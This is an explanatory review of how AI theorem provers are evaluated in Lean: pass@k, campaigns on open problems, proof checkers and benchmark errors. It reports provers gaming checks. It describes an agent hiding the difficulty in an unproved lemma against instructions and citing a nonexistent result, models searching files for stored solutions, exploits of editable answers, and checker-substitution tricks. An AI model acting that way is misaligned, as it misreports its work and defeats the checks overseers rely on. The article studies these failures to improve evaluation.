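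Zhou tested this on mathematics problems with final answers, using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. After ordinary training, the model no longer solved some problems that the original model had solved between about once in 500 attempts and once in 10. Zhou also tried a version that checks eight attempts by the original model at each problem. If none is correct, training on that problem is designed to preserve the original model's behaviour instead of improving it. Over three training runs, this version gave better results than ordinary training at both pass@1 and large k.

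### When further attempts repeat earlier ones

Burton tested DeepSeek's reinforcement-trained version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on the 244 miniF2F test problems. The model solved 38 with 16 attempts per problem, 42 with 32, and still 42 with 64. On nearly half the problems, every attempt in the 64-attempt test began with the same tactic.

Burton then varied the prompts, mostly by making the model begin with a different tactic from a fixed list. This raised the totals to 55, 58 and 60. With 16 attempts, rewording the instructions left the total at 38 and adding meaningless comments lowered it to 25, so the benefit of the tactic list did not come only from making the prompts different. In three repeated tests with 16 attempts, the list added 17, 9 and 11 problems.

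Lean's automation explains only a small part of the improvement. Burton examined 24 newly solved problems and found three in which the opening tactic essentially completed the proof by itself. The paper's main comparison, however, lists only 20 new solves.

Most of the gain came on problems that other provers solved easily, so the model's repeated failures didn't show that it couldn't solve these problems. The success rate p in the pass@k formula depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, and it can be close to zero with one prompt and much higher with another.

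The size of the effect may be unusual, however. Burton reports that the model solved 17% of miniF2F in 32 ordinary attempts, while He and colleagues report 49% for the same model and number of attempts. Burton used a temperature of 0.6, compared with 1 in the developers' tests, and lower temperatures make attempts more alike. The lack of progress between 32 and 64 attempts comes from one run. Goedel-Prover, which was trained on existing proofs without reinforcement learning, solved about ten fewer problems on average with the fixed openings.

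Most of the model's proving ability came before reinforcement learning, although Burton argues that reinforcement learning both created and narrowed it. Burton's reason is that the base model proved nothing with or without the openings, but the base model had also not gone through supervised training on existing proofs. He and colleagues found that after supervised training alone, the model scored 47.1% with 32 attempts. DeepSeek's developers got the base model to solve nearly a third of miniF2F by including three example proofs in the prompt.

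Neither Burton nor Zhou repeated He and colleagues' comparison at hundreds of attempts with a newer prover. He and colleagues warn that models that reason at length before answering may behave differently, so these results may not apply to current systems.

### Training a prover for many attempts

Ordinary supervised training can also lower scores at large k. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer competition mathematics problems without writing out reasoning. Between the first and fourth pass through the training data, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while the score with about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%.

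They attribute this to overconfidence. The model put more and more of its probability on one answer, which was often wrong, leaving less for alternatives. A large-k score on final answers, such as the 82.5%, may also be weak evidence of reasoning, since this model wrote none and could guess many of the answers.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues changed the training objective so that it matched the planned number of attempts N. Standard training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the correct text. Their version minimises

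−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This is the same as standard training when N = 1. When N is large, raising the probability p of the correct answer much above 1/N helps little, because N attempts will probably find the answer anyway. With N = 256, a correct answer that already has a probability of 2% gets only about 3% of its normal weight in training, which leaves more probability for other answers.

The experiments tested the idea in Lean with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes one tactic at a time. Each attempt followed a single path until it found a proof, made an invalid step or reached a length limit. With about 4,000 attempts per problem, the model solved 37.4% of miniF2F after standard training and 38.7% after training with the new objective applied to whole proofs.

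Applying the objective to each tactic lets researchers choose roughly how many alternatives the model considers at every step. With eight equally likely alternatives, the model would write a particular four-step proof once in 8^4 = 4,096 attempts. With 32, it would write that proof about once in a million attempts. A wider search is therefore better at finding unusual short proofs but worse at finding long ones. With eight alternatives, the best setting they tried, the model solved 39.5% of miniF2F. Standard training needed five times as many attempts to reach the same score, although this comparison slightly favors the new method because it uses the best of several settings.

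Five models, each trained with a different setting, together solved 43.6% of miniF2F and 62.2% of a set of theorems from Mathlib. The standard model, given the same total number of attempts, solved 39.5% and 57.0%. Using several different models therefore helped more than giving one model extra attempts. But five separately trained standard models might also have found different proofs, so the gain may not have come from the different settings.

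These experiments make it harder to use large-k scores to compare how much mathematics two provers know, because a developer can raise the score by making the model's attempts more varied, even if this lowers pass@1.

### How far a large-k score supports a claim of ability

There is a strong argument for treating large-k success as ability if the budget is realistic. A user who can run 8,192 attempts needs only one to succeed to get a checked proof. Finding a long proof at that budget also requires the model to make nearly all the right choices, so chance plays a much smaller part than it does in blind search. Results from He and colleagues show that training can make use of rare successes when the reward favours them, so a large-k score may also indicate what a model could learn to do more reliably.

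The best argument against this reading is that the model may have memorized the proof, or Lean's tactics may have completed most of it automatically. Even if neither happened, success on one kind of theorem may not carry over to another. Goedel-Prover-V2 32B solved 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, but only 11.3% of Letson and colleagues' unfinished proofs, less than three percentage points above the tactic-only baseline.

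Some of that drop has other causes. Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained on an older version of Lean, the tasks often require only part of a proof, and some may be impossible. Still, Letson and colleagues found that both specialised provers they tested did relatively better on benchmark problems than on other kinds of project. A large-k score is therefore good evidence that a system can prove similar theorems at the stated budget, but weak evidence that it can prove other kinds.

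## Large runs on unsolved problems

Most benchmark theorems have published proofs, which a model may have seen in training. Open problems largely avoid this difficulty, and a checked proof of one is valuable whatever it cost. But a single success shows only that a model can solve such a problem. Estimating how often it succeeds, and at what cost, requires the number of problems tried, the number of attempts at each and the total spending.

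### Two provers on published lists

Formal Conjectures lists research problems as Lean statements, so a team that runs its prover on a fixed part of the list can count failures as well as successes. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the full version of AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems then in the collection. They also tried 492 open questions that Google's Gemini had translated into Lean from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 targets from Formal Conjectures that they selected as open.

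| Prover and problems | Tried | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS questions | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| h1, open Formal Conjectures targets | 236 | 8 | 3.4% |

The nine Erdős results are formal statements from seven numbered problems. Two of the statements are variants of the main question, and one of these did not come from Erdős. Problem 125, open since 1996, concerds the sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The agent proved that these sums have lower density zero, so they are very sparse in arbitrarily long initial stretches of the whole numbers.

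AlphaProof Nexus spent up to 3,000 episodes on each Erdős problem. An episode is one conversation with the model, which allows up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof. The published cost is a few hundred dollars per problem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues warn that this excludes part of the cost of discovery, because they had to search all 353 problems to find the nine that the agent could solve. At $300 per search, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure is probably higher, since the failed searches had no proof to end them early.

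A second campaign would probably not settle the same nine problems. When Tsoukalas and colleagues reran the full agent on six of them, single attempts succeeded about 72% of the time on average. If the other three are similar and the original searches were like the reruns, a repeat of the campaign would miss two or three of the nine. It might also settle some problems that the first campaign missed.

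Tsoukalas and colleagues later gave the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus 100 attempts at each of the nine problems that the full version had solved, and it solved all nine. They did not test it on the other 344, so it is unknown how many of those it would have solved, or how many of the nine it would have solved in its own run on all 353.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the best unfinished proofs from a random sample of the failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that was a slight rewording of the target, even when instructed not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved and claimed it was an established result, but the researchers found that no such result existed. These failures suggest that on some problems the agent was not close to a proof, although they don't show whether a longer search would have found another approach.

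People contributed little to the Erdős proofs themselves, but experts checked after each success that the Lean statement matched the original question. For two problems, the agent first proved a version that used the wrong notion of density, then succeeded again after the researchers corrected the statement. The OEIS total of 44 includes only proofs that human reviewers confirmed were of correctly formalised and previously unproved conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not say how many other accepted proofs the reviewers discarded.

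Their collaborations with mathematicians involved more human help. Problem 57 on mathematician Ben Green's list asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. The agent solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, and the agent could not settle that version directly. After a numerical search suggested a counterexample, the researchers stated it in Lean and the agent proved that it worked. The agent also solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry. For the successes in optimisation, graph theory and quantum optics, the paper doesn't give the number of other questions the collaborators tried.

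h1's eight results include three OEIS conjectures, two about graphs, and the existence of a highly entangled quantum state of nine particles. Another is a variant of Erdős 138, which concerns van der Waerden numbers. The number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however one colours the numbers from 1 to N with two colours, some k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. h1 proved that W(k) grows faster than 2^k. AlphaProof Nexus had proved a different variant, that the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit.

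Moalla and colleagues had to correct the statements of both graph conjectures before h1 proved them. Counting the corrected versions is reasonable because they are the ones mathematicians care about. Without them, h1 settled six of the 236 statements as the collection gave them, or 2.5%. The paper's account of this run doesn't include its cost or the number of attempts per target, so it doesn't show what budget produced these results.

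The difference between 3.4% and 2.5% does not show that h1 is the better prover, because chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few successes. The targets also differed, and h1 ran later with a newer model, after AlphaProof Nexus and other systems had settled some of the easier problems.

### Ten results with no count of failures

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them a selection and says each resolves, or makes substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. People used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model later wrote Lean versions.

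According to a passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the figure as up to $2,000 per problem, which would make the total up to ten times as large. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent money on without solving.

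That number changes what the result means. Suppose the ten solutions cost $2,000 in total, or $200 each, and each problem the model failed to solve also cost $200.

| Problems tried | Share solved | Total cost | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 | $200 |
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The ten proofs are the same in every row, but a mathematician with a similar problem and $200 to spend could expect a solution in the case described by the first row and would have a 1% chance of one in the case described by the last. Failed searches usually run longer than successful ones, and if they did here, the last two rows understate the cost.

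The number of solved problems can also be misleading. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Checking a proof's validity in Lean doesn't show how much of the work someone else had already done.

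### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and, this time, disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model. The number was roughly 4,000, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so 722 manuscripts do not mean 722 solved problems, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out.

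Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9.3%. One family might answer several of the problems posed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved problems that the company left out. Some of the published proofs may also be wrong.

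Lean has checked formal versions of about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 results, or 4% of the problems posed. The other 58% are claims in ordinary mathematical language, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them may contain errors. The day after the release, it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error in a proof, which reduced the total to 719.

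The formal share measures how much of the checking is complete, so it will rise as OpenAI adds more Lean versions, even if the model solves no new problems. The 2.5% for AlphaProof Nexus, by contrast, comes from searches that ended only when Lean accepted a proof or the agent reached its limit.

OpenAI also estimated that each result took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Only OpenAI can convert this unit into tokens or operations. Because the average is per result, it may exclude problems that produced no result. If those also took three hours each, the whole evaluation used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published family.

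People outside OpenAI cannot repeat the run because the company has not released the model or its name, and International Business Times reports that it did not publish the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute used. The group did not endorse the proofs. Exame reports that the group also asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that researchers cannot use.

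Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, so the success rate across the 4,000 problems is more meaningful than a rate across unrelated projects would be. Two of the most prominent claims, a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects and a result about the Riemann zeta function, did not come from that procedure. The success rate and the three-hour average are a poor guide to what those two results required.

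### Reports about one problem

Some announcements concern a single problem and so do not give the number of problems tried. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes what it calls the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature. The problem's wording on the Erdős problems website was vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. GPT-5.2 Pro gave an informal argument, and Aristotle, a prover that writes Lean, turned it into a formal proof on 6 January 2026. "Autonomously" refers to how the systems found the mathematics. The paper does not give the number of other Erdős problems that people had tried on the same two systems without success.

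KoishiChan, a contributor to the website, had often found solutions in the literature to problems that people thought an AI had solved first, but found none for problem 728. One could still exist, and a model might have read it in training.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI stated its results fully in Lean. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. This could count as a single attempt using up to 880,000 agent-hours, although some agents may have spent much of the time waiting for others.

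The Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous problem in this group, is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function other than the negative even integers have real part 1/2. If true, it would imply that the prime numbers are spread very evenly. Levent Alpöge published a four-page statement alongside the Lean code of 20 November, but no proof that people could read.

The next day's certification covered the formal statement as well as the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a generalised version, but the certification covers only the classical one. In December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that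 no person yet fully understood the proof.

The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in that proof does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and he wrote that near the end the model "far outpaced me". Because an expert contributed substantially, the result can't be credited to the internal version of Claude alone.

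Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks. Press reports give no figures for tokens, money or abandoned approaches, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude the mathematician used. These gaps matter less than they would for a short proof, because nobody could find a valid proof of this problem by making many random attempts. The success is therefore strong evidence of ability even without a known budget, but it doesn't show how often the same collaboration would succeed on another problem or how large a budget a second success would need.

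Anthropic says that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when first asked, but produced a different new result. Without that result, the company might never have mentioned the failure. OpenAI's October release also included a weaker claim, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Several groups were evidently working on the problem, and any estimate of how likely AI systems were to solve it should include their unsuccessful attempts.

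### What a success rate on open problems measures

The share of open problems that a prover settles depends heavily on the list, because "open" covers both problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades and problems that hardly anyone has tried. AlphaProof Nexus settled 2.5% of Erdős problems and more than three times that share of OEIS questions. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that its successes were concentrated in fields where Mathlib is well developed and problems often split into manageable parts. Its rate on Erdős problems is therefore a poor forecast for a list in another field.

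The lists also get harder as provers work through them. Suppose current provers can solve ten of the 100 open problems on a list. The first prover to try the list scores 10%. If the curators then remove the solved problems, a second prover with the same ability scores zero on the remaining 90. A later prover can therefore be considerably better than an earlier one and still have a lower success rate, so a fair comparison requires running both provers on the same version of the list.

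Failed proof attempts are weak evidence about an unsolved problem, because the conjecture may be false or misstated, or its proof may need theory that nobody has developed.

A team can remove much of the uncertainty by publishing its problem list, number of attempts and spending limit before the run, then reporting every outcome. Public collections such as Formal Conjectures make the list easy to publish, because a team can cite a fixed version. The team would still have to record the resources used in failed searches, which neither AlphaProof Nexus's published average nor OpenAI's three-hour estimate clearly includes.

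## Audits of accepted proofs and of the statements they prove

A count of accepted proofs can mislead even when a team reports all its attempts and spending. A file may pass a weak check without proving its statement, or the statement may differ from the problem it is named after. Audits have found both kinds of error, and a large budget gives a prover more chances to produce a proof that is accepted because of one.

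### What the kernel certifies

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent, so trusting a proof requires trusting the axioms it uses. The Lean Language Reference gives an example in which a user adds a false axiom and then proves that 2 = 5.

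The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the proof or any lemma it relies on elsewhere in the project has a gap, the list also includes `sorryAx`.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only the proof. As the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out, anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of several famous conjectures, including the Riemann Hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

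### Final validation

A file can also keep a theorem's wording but change the meaning of a symbol in it. In May 2025, Jason Rute posted an example, a theorem that looked false but passed Lean's official checks, including the axiom list. The kernel correctly accepted the proof because the theorem was true under the altered meaning. Rute warned that provers trained by reinforcement learning could find and repeat such tricks, and he proposed that Lean adopt a stricter official checker.

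The existing tool SafeVerify catches these substitutions because it compares compiled files instead of text. Every theorem in the original file must have a counterpart in the submission with the same name and an identical statement, and finished definitions must be unchanged. SafeVerify does not recheck imported libraries, and it cannot stop a file from tampering with the computer during compilation, so users need to compile submissions in isolation.

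Comparator, a newer tool from Lean's developers, has this isolation built in. It builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the proof, and replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, where the submitted code cannot interfere. The Lean Language Reference calls this the "gold standard" and recommends it for untrusted proofs in high-risk settings. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code. Moalla and colleagues nevertheless chose SafeVerify for h1, adding isolation they built themselves, because SafeVerify accepts disproofs and Comparator's sandbox did not work on their system.

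Strict checking takes time, so some tools skip parts of it. Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a checker that trusts the Lean environment in order to handle many proofs, and recommends isolated checkers for untrusted code.

Even with Comparator, a user has to trust the kernel, the sandbox and the original statement. A second kernel reduces the dependence on the first, but additional kernels cannot detect that the original statement is wrong. According to Lean (2026), anyone can build a kernel and submit it to a public collection. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) used Comparator with nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, on two large software verification problems.

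### How a large budget magnifies a flaw

Suppose a checker has a flaw, and each attempt has a small probability q of exploiting it, deliberately or by accident. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes without a real proof is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.001, this is 0.1% for one attempt, 3.2% for 32, and about 87% for 2,048 (1 − 0.999^2048). A prover that can't prove any of 100 theorems would therefore get credit for about 87 of them with 2,048 attempts at each. False successes follow the same formula as pass@k, so their curve looks just like a curve of real successes.

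If a flaw let a false proof be accepted in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, the false successes would be mostly on hard problems. When a prover has a 50% chance of producing a valid proof in each attempt, its first accepted proof is valid 99.8% of the time. When that chance is 1 in 10,000, its first accepted proof is ten times as likely to be false as valid. A flaw that barely affects pass@1 could therefore explain most of the additional problems a prover appears to solve at pass@2048.

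A low k doesn't prevent exploited flaws from inflating an agent's score, because one attempt may include thousands of checks, and the agent can use Lean's replies to find a flaw. Moalla and colleagues saw models use a Lean tool to search the computer's files for a stored solution. There was none, but the searches used up budget, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to discourage such searches.

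If stricter validation cut q, the chance of a false success on a single attempt, to one in a million, the chance of a false success in 2,048 attempts would fall to 0.2%. The stricter validation has to run during the search, because a prover that stops when a weak check accepts a false proof loses the chance to find a real one. If the strict check rejects the proof only afterwards, the prover's score will be too low.

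### Proofs that rely on compiled code

With `native_decide`, Lean could accept a false theorem if the compiled program gave a different result from the kernel's definitions. External checkers cannot repeat the calculation because they have no access to the compiler. The Lean Language Reference describes limited uses inside honest tactics as generally trustworthy, so a proof that breaks a ban on compiled evaluation may still be correct.

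Moalla and colleagues removed AxProverBase's 35 proofs of this kind, which lowered its score, perhaps by too much. AxProverBase had stopped searching because its own checker accepted the proofs, whereas h1 could continue after SafeVerify rejected such a proof. Some of the 35 might also have been repairable, since SafeVerify's documentation mentions a tool that replaces such calculations with explicit proofs. One plot in the h1 paper still uses the counts from before the removal, which favours AxProverBase.

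The choice of permitted axioms can also separate systems that otherwise have equal scores. Lwin tested coding agents on 100 theorems from VeriSoftBench, a set of software verification tasks, and six configurations solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules. When Lwin allowed only the three standard axioms, their totals ranged from 88 to 96. Lemmas already in the projects can contain gaps or compiled evaluation, and a new proof that uses them inherits the extra axioms, so an agent's lower score under the stricter rule may not be due to its own work.

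Lwin's system also has a second model session review each proof that passes the automatic checks. The reviewer has no access to how the first session reached its proof, and it looks for weakened statements, altered answers and circular arguments. On PutnamBench, the system got all 672 problems accepted, ten of them only after a second review. The reviews accounted for $1.20 of the average cost of $4.72 per problem. They add a safeguard, but a language model can be poor at judging what a formal statement means.

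### miniF2F against the original problems

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, measured how often a system could solve the benchmark's problems when they were stated in ordinary English. One model translated each problem into Lean, and another tried to prove the translation. A proof counted only if the statement it proved matched the original problem. Earlier work had reported 97% accuracy for the best translator and about 69% for a strong prover. If errors in the two stages were independent, the combined accuracy would be about 67%, but the best result they measured was about 36%.

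That headline figure is lower than the paper's detailed results, where the strongest pair of models reached 49.2% on the test problems. This is still far below 67%, partly because the translator's score relied on a language model as judge. When Lean experts checked the translations, measured accuracy fell from 97% to 66%. The judge had often treated small differences as harmless when they changed the meaning.

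The benchmark had errors too. The English and Lean versions of more than half of its 488 problems did not match. The researchers corrected over 300 Lean statements and released the result as miniF2F-v2. The strongest pair then reached 69.7% on the test problems, an improvement of 20 points. The models had not changed, so the improvement came from the benchmark.

Provers that start from the Lean statements scored lower on the corrected version. The table shows how many problems the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with 32 attempts per problem. The fourth row is the total minus the first three groups.

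| Test problems | Number | Solved, original | Solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable as originally stated | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| All others | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| Total | 244 | 179 | 166 |

Unprovable statements had lowered the prover's score by five problems, while simplified statements, such as those with a helpful extra assumption or an easier goal, had raised it by 17. Together, they had raised the score from 68.1% to 73.4%.

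All five provers in the study lost between 5 and 10 percentage points on the corrected problems, but their ranking stayed the same. The three groups of errors do not always explain the loss. Goedel-Prover-V2, for example, solved 19 fewer problems, falling from 82.0% to 74.2%, but the groups account for a net loss of only two. Corrections to the other statements, chance, or both may explain the rest.

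Ospanov and colleagues also made a harder version that follows the original competitions more closely. The prover has to find the answer wherever a contestant would have had to, and multiple-choice problems include all the options. DeepSeek's model scored 64.4% on it, and Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 72.5%.

The version of the benchmark that Ospanov and colleagues examined had 13 unprovable test statements, so no prover could legitimately score above 94.7% on it. The 100% that Mistral claims for Leanstral 1.5 must therefore come from a version with those statements repaired, so it is not directly comparable with older scores.

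### Missing hypotheses and editable answers

Moalla and colleagues found errors in Formal Conjectures when h1 produced surprisingly short disproofs of famous problems. One of these problems was a four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture, which says, roughly, that a smooth space with the same general shape as a sphere is a sphere. The Lean statement left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Without it, the statement also covered some spaces for which the claim is false. A contributor to Formal Conjectures added the condition and a Lean counterexample to the old version in September 2026.

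The effect of such an error on a score depends on whether disproofs count. A false statement stays unsolved and makes the score too low if only proofs count, but it becomes an easy success and makes the score too high if disproofs count as well. A team that accepts disproofs therefore needs to examine the short ones carefully before claiming to have settled a conjecture.

Other statements described a different problem from the source. The Lean version of a problem from Ben Green's list used one number as the answer for every N, although the true answer depends on N. The formal versions of two of the Erdős problems counted the edges of a graph, although the original question was about its vertices.

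A prover can also exploit a problem that asks for an unknown value. The Lean file leaves the definition of the answer unfinished, and the prover may be able to fill it with a copy of the quantity it was supposed to calculate. The prover then has to prove only that the quantity equals itself. SafeVerify can accept such a proof because it allows changes to unfinished definitions, which the prover is meant to complete. Moalla and colleagues did not count these proofs, which would inflate a score. They fixed the answer in advance or required it to meet further conditions, and dropped problems where neither approach preserved the mathematical question.

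A flawed problem statement probably lowered h1's score on PutnamBench. Its main run with GPT-5.5 missed two problems, including A5 from 2013. After the benchmark's maintainers corrected the statement of A5, h1 solved it in seven of eight new attempts.

Corrections can also reduce the number of problems solved, because a proof of a statement that was too easy may not prove the corrected version. h1's total of 672 includes proofs from before the corrections, so to claim 672 on the corrected statements, a team would have to check the old proofs against every statement that changed. This requires running Lean but no new search.

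### Comparing scores across versions

Lean has a new release every month, and Mathlib usually changes many times a day. The Lean community warns that a proof that compiles on one computer may fail on another with different versions, or on the same computer later. A proof may fail only because a lemma was renamed, so checking an old proof fairly requires the versions it was written for. SafeVerify has separate editions for this, including one for Lean 4.9.0 to check DeepSeek-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs and one for Lean 4.15.0 to check Kimina-Prover's.

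A newer version of Lean can raise scores through stronger tactics, but it can also lower an older prover's score, because commands and lemma names the prover learned in training may no longer work. Ospanov and colleagues ran three of the provers they tested on Lean 4.9.0, the version those provers' developers had used, and Kimina-Prover on 4.17.0. This avoids penalising older provers for their age, but gives the provers different tools.

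Teams can reduce the confusion by recording the benchmark revision, the Lean version and the Mathlib version. Moalla and colleagues list all three for every benchmark they used. Their main PutnamBench run used a revision from 23 July 2026, and the extra attempts used one from 26 August, both with Lean 4.27.0. But for FormalQualBench and the 2026 olympiad, their set-up downloaded whatever revision was current, and they identified the revisions only on 25 September.

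Records alone can't show how much of a higher score comes from a better prover. To measure that, a team would need to run the old and new provers on the same corrected statements, with the same rules for accepting proofs. If the older prover doesn't support the new version of Lean, the team could translate the corrected statements into the version it does support.
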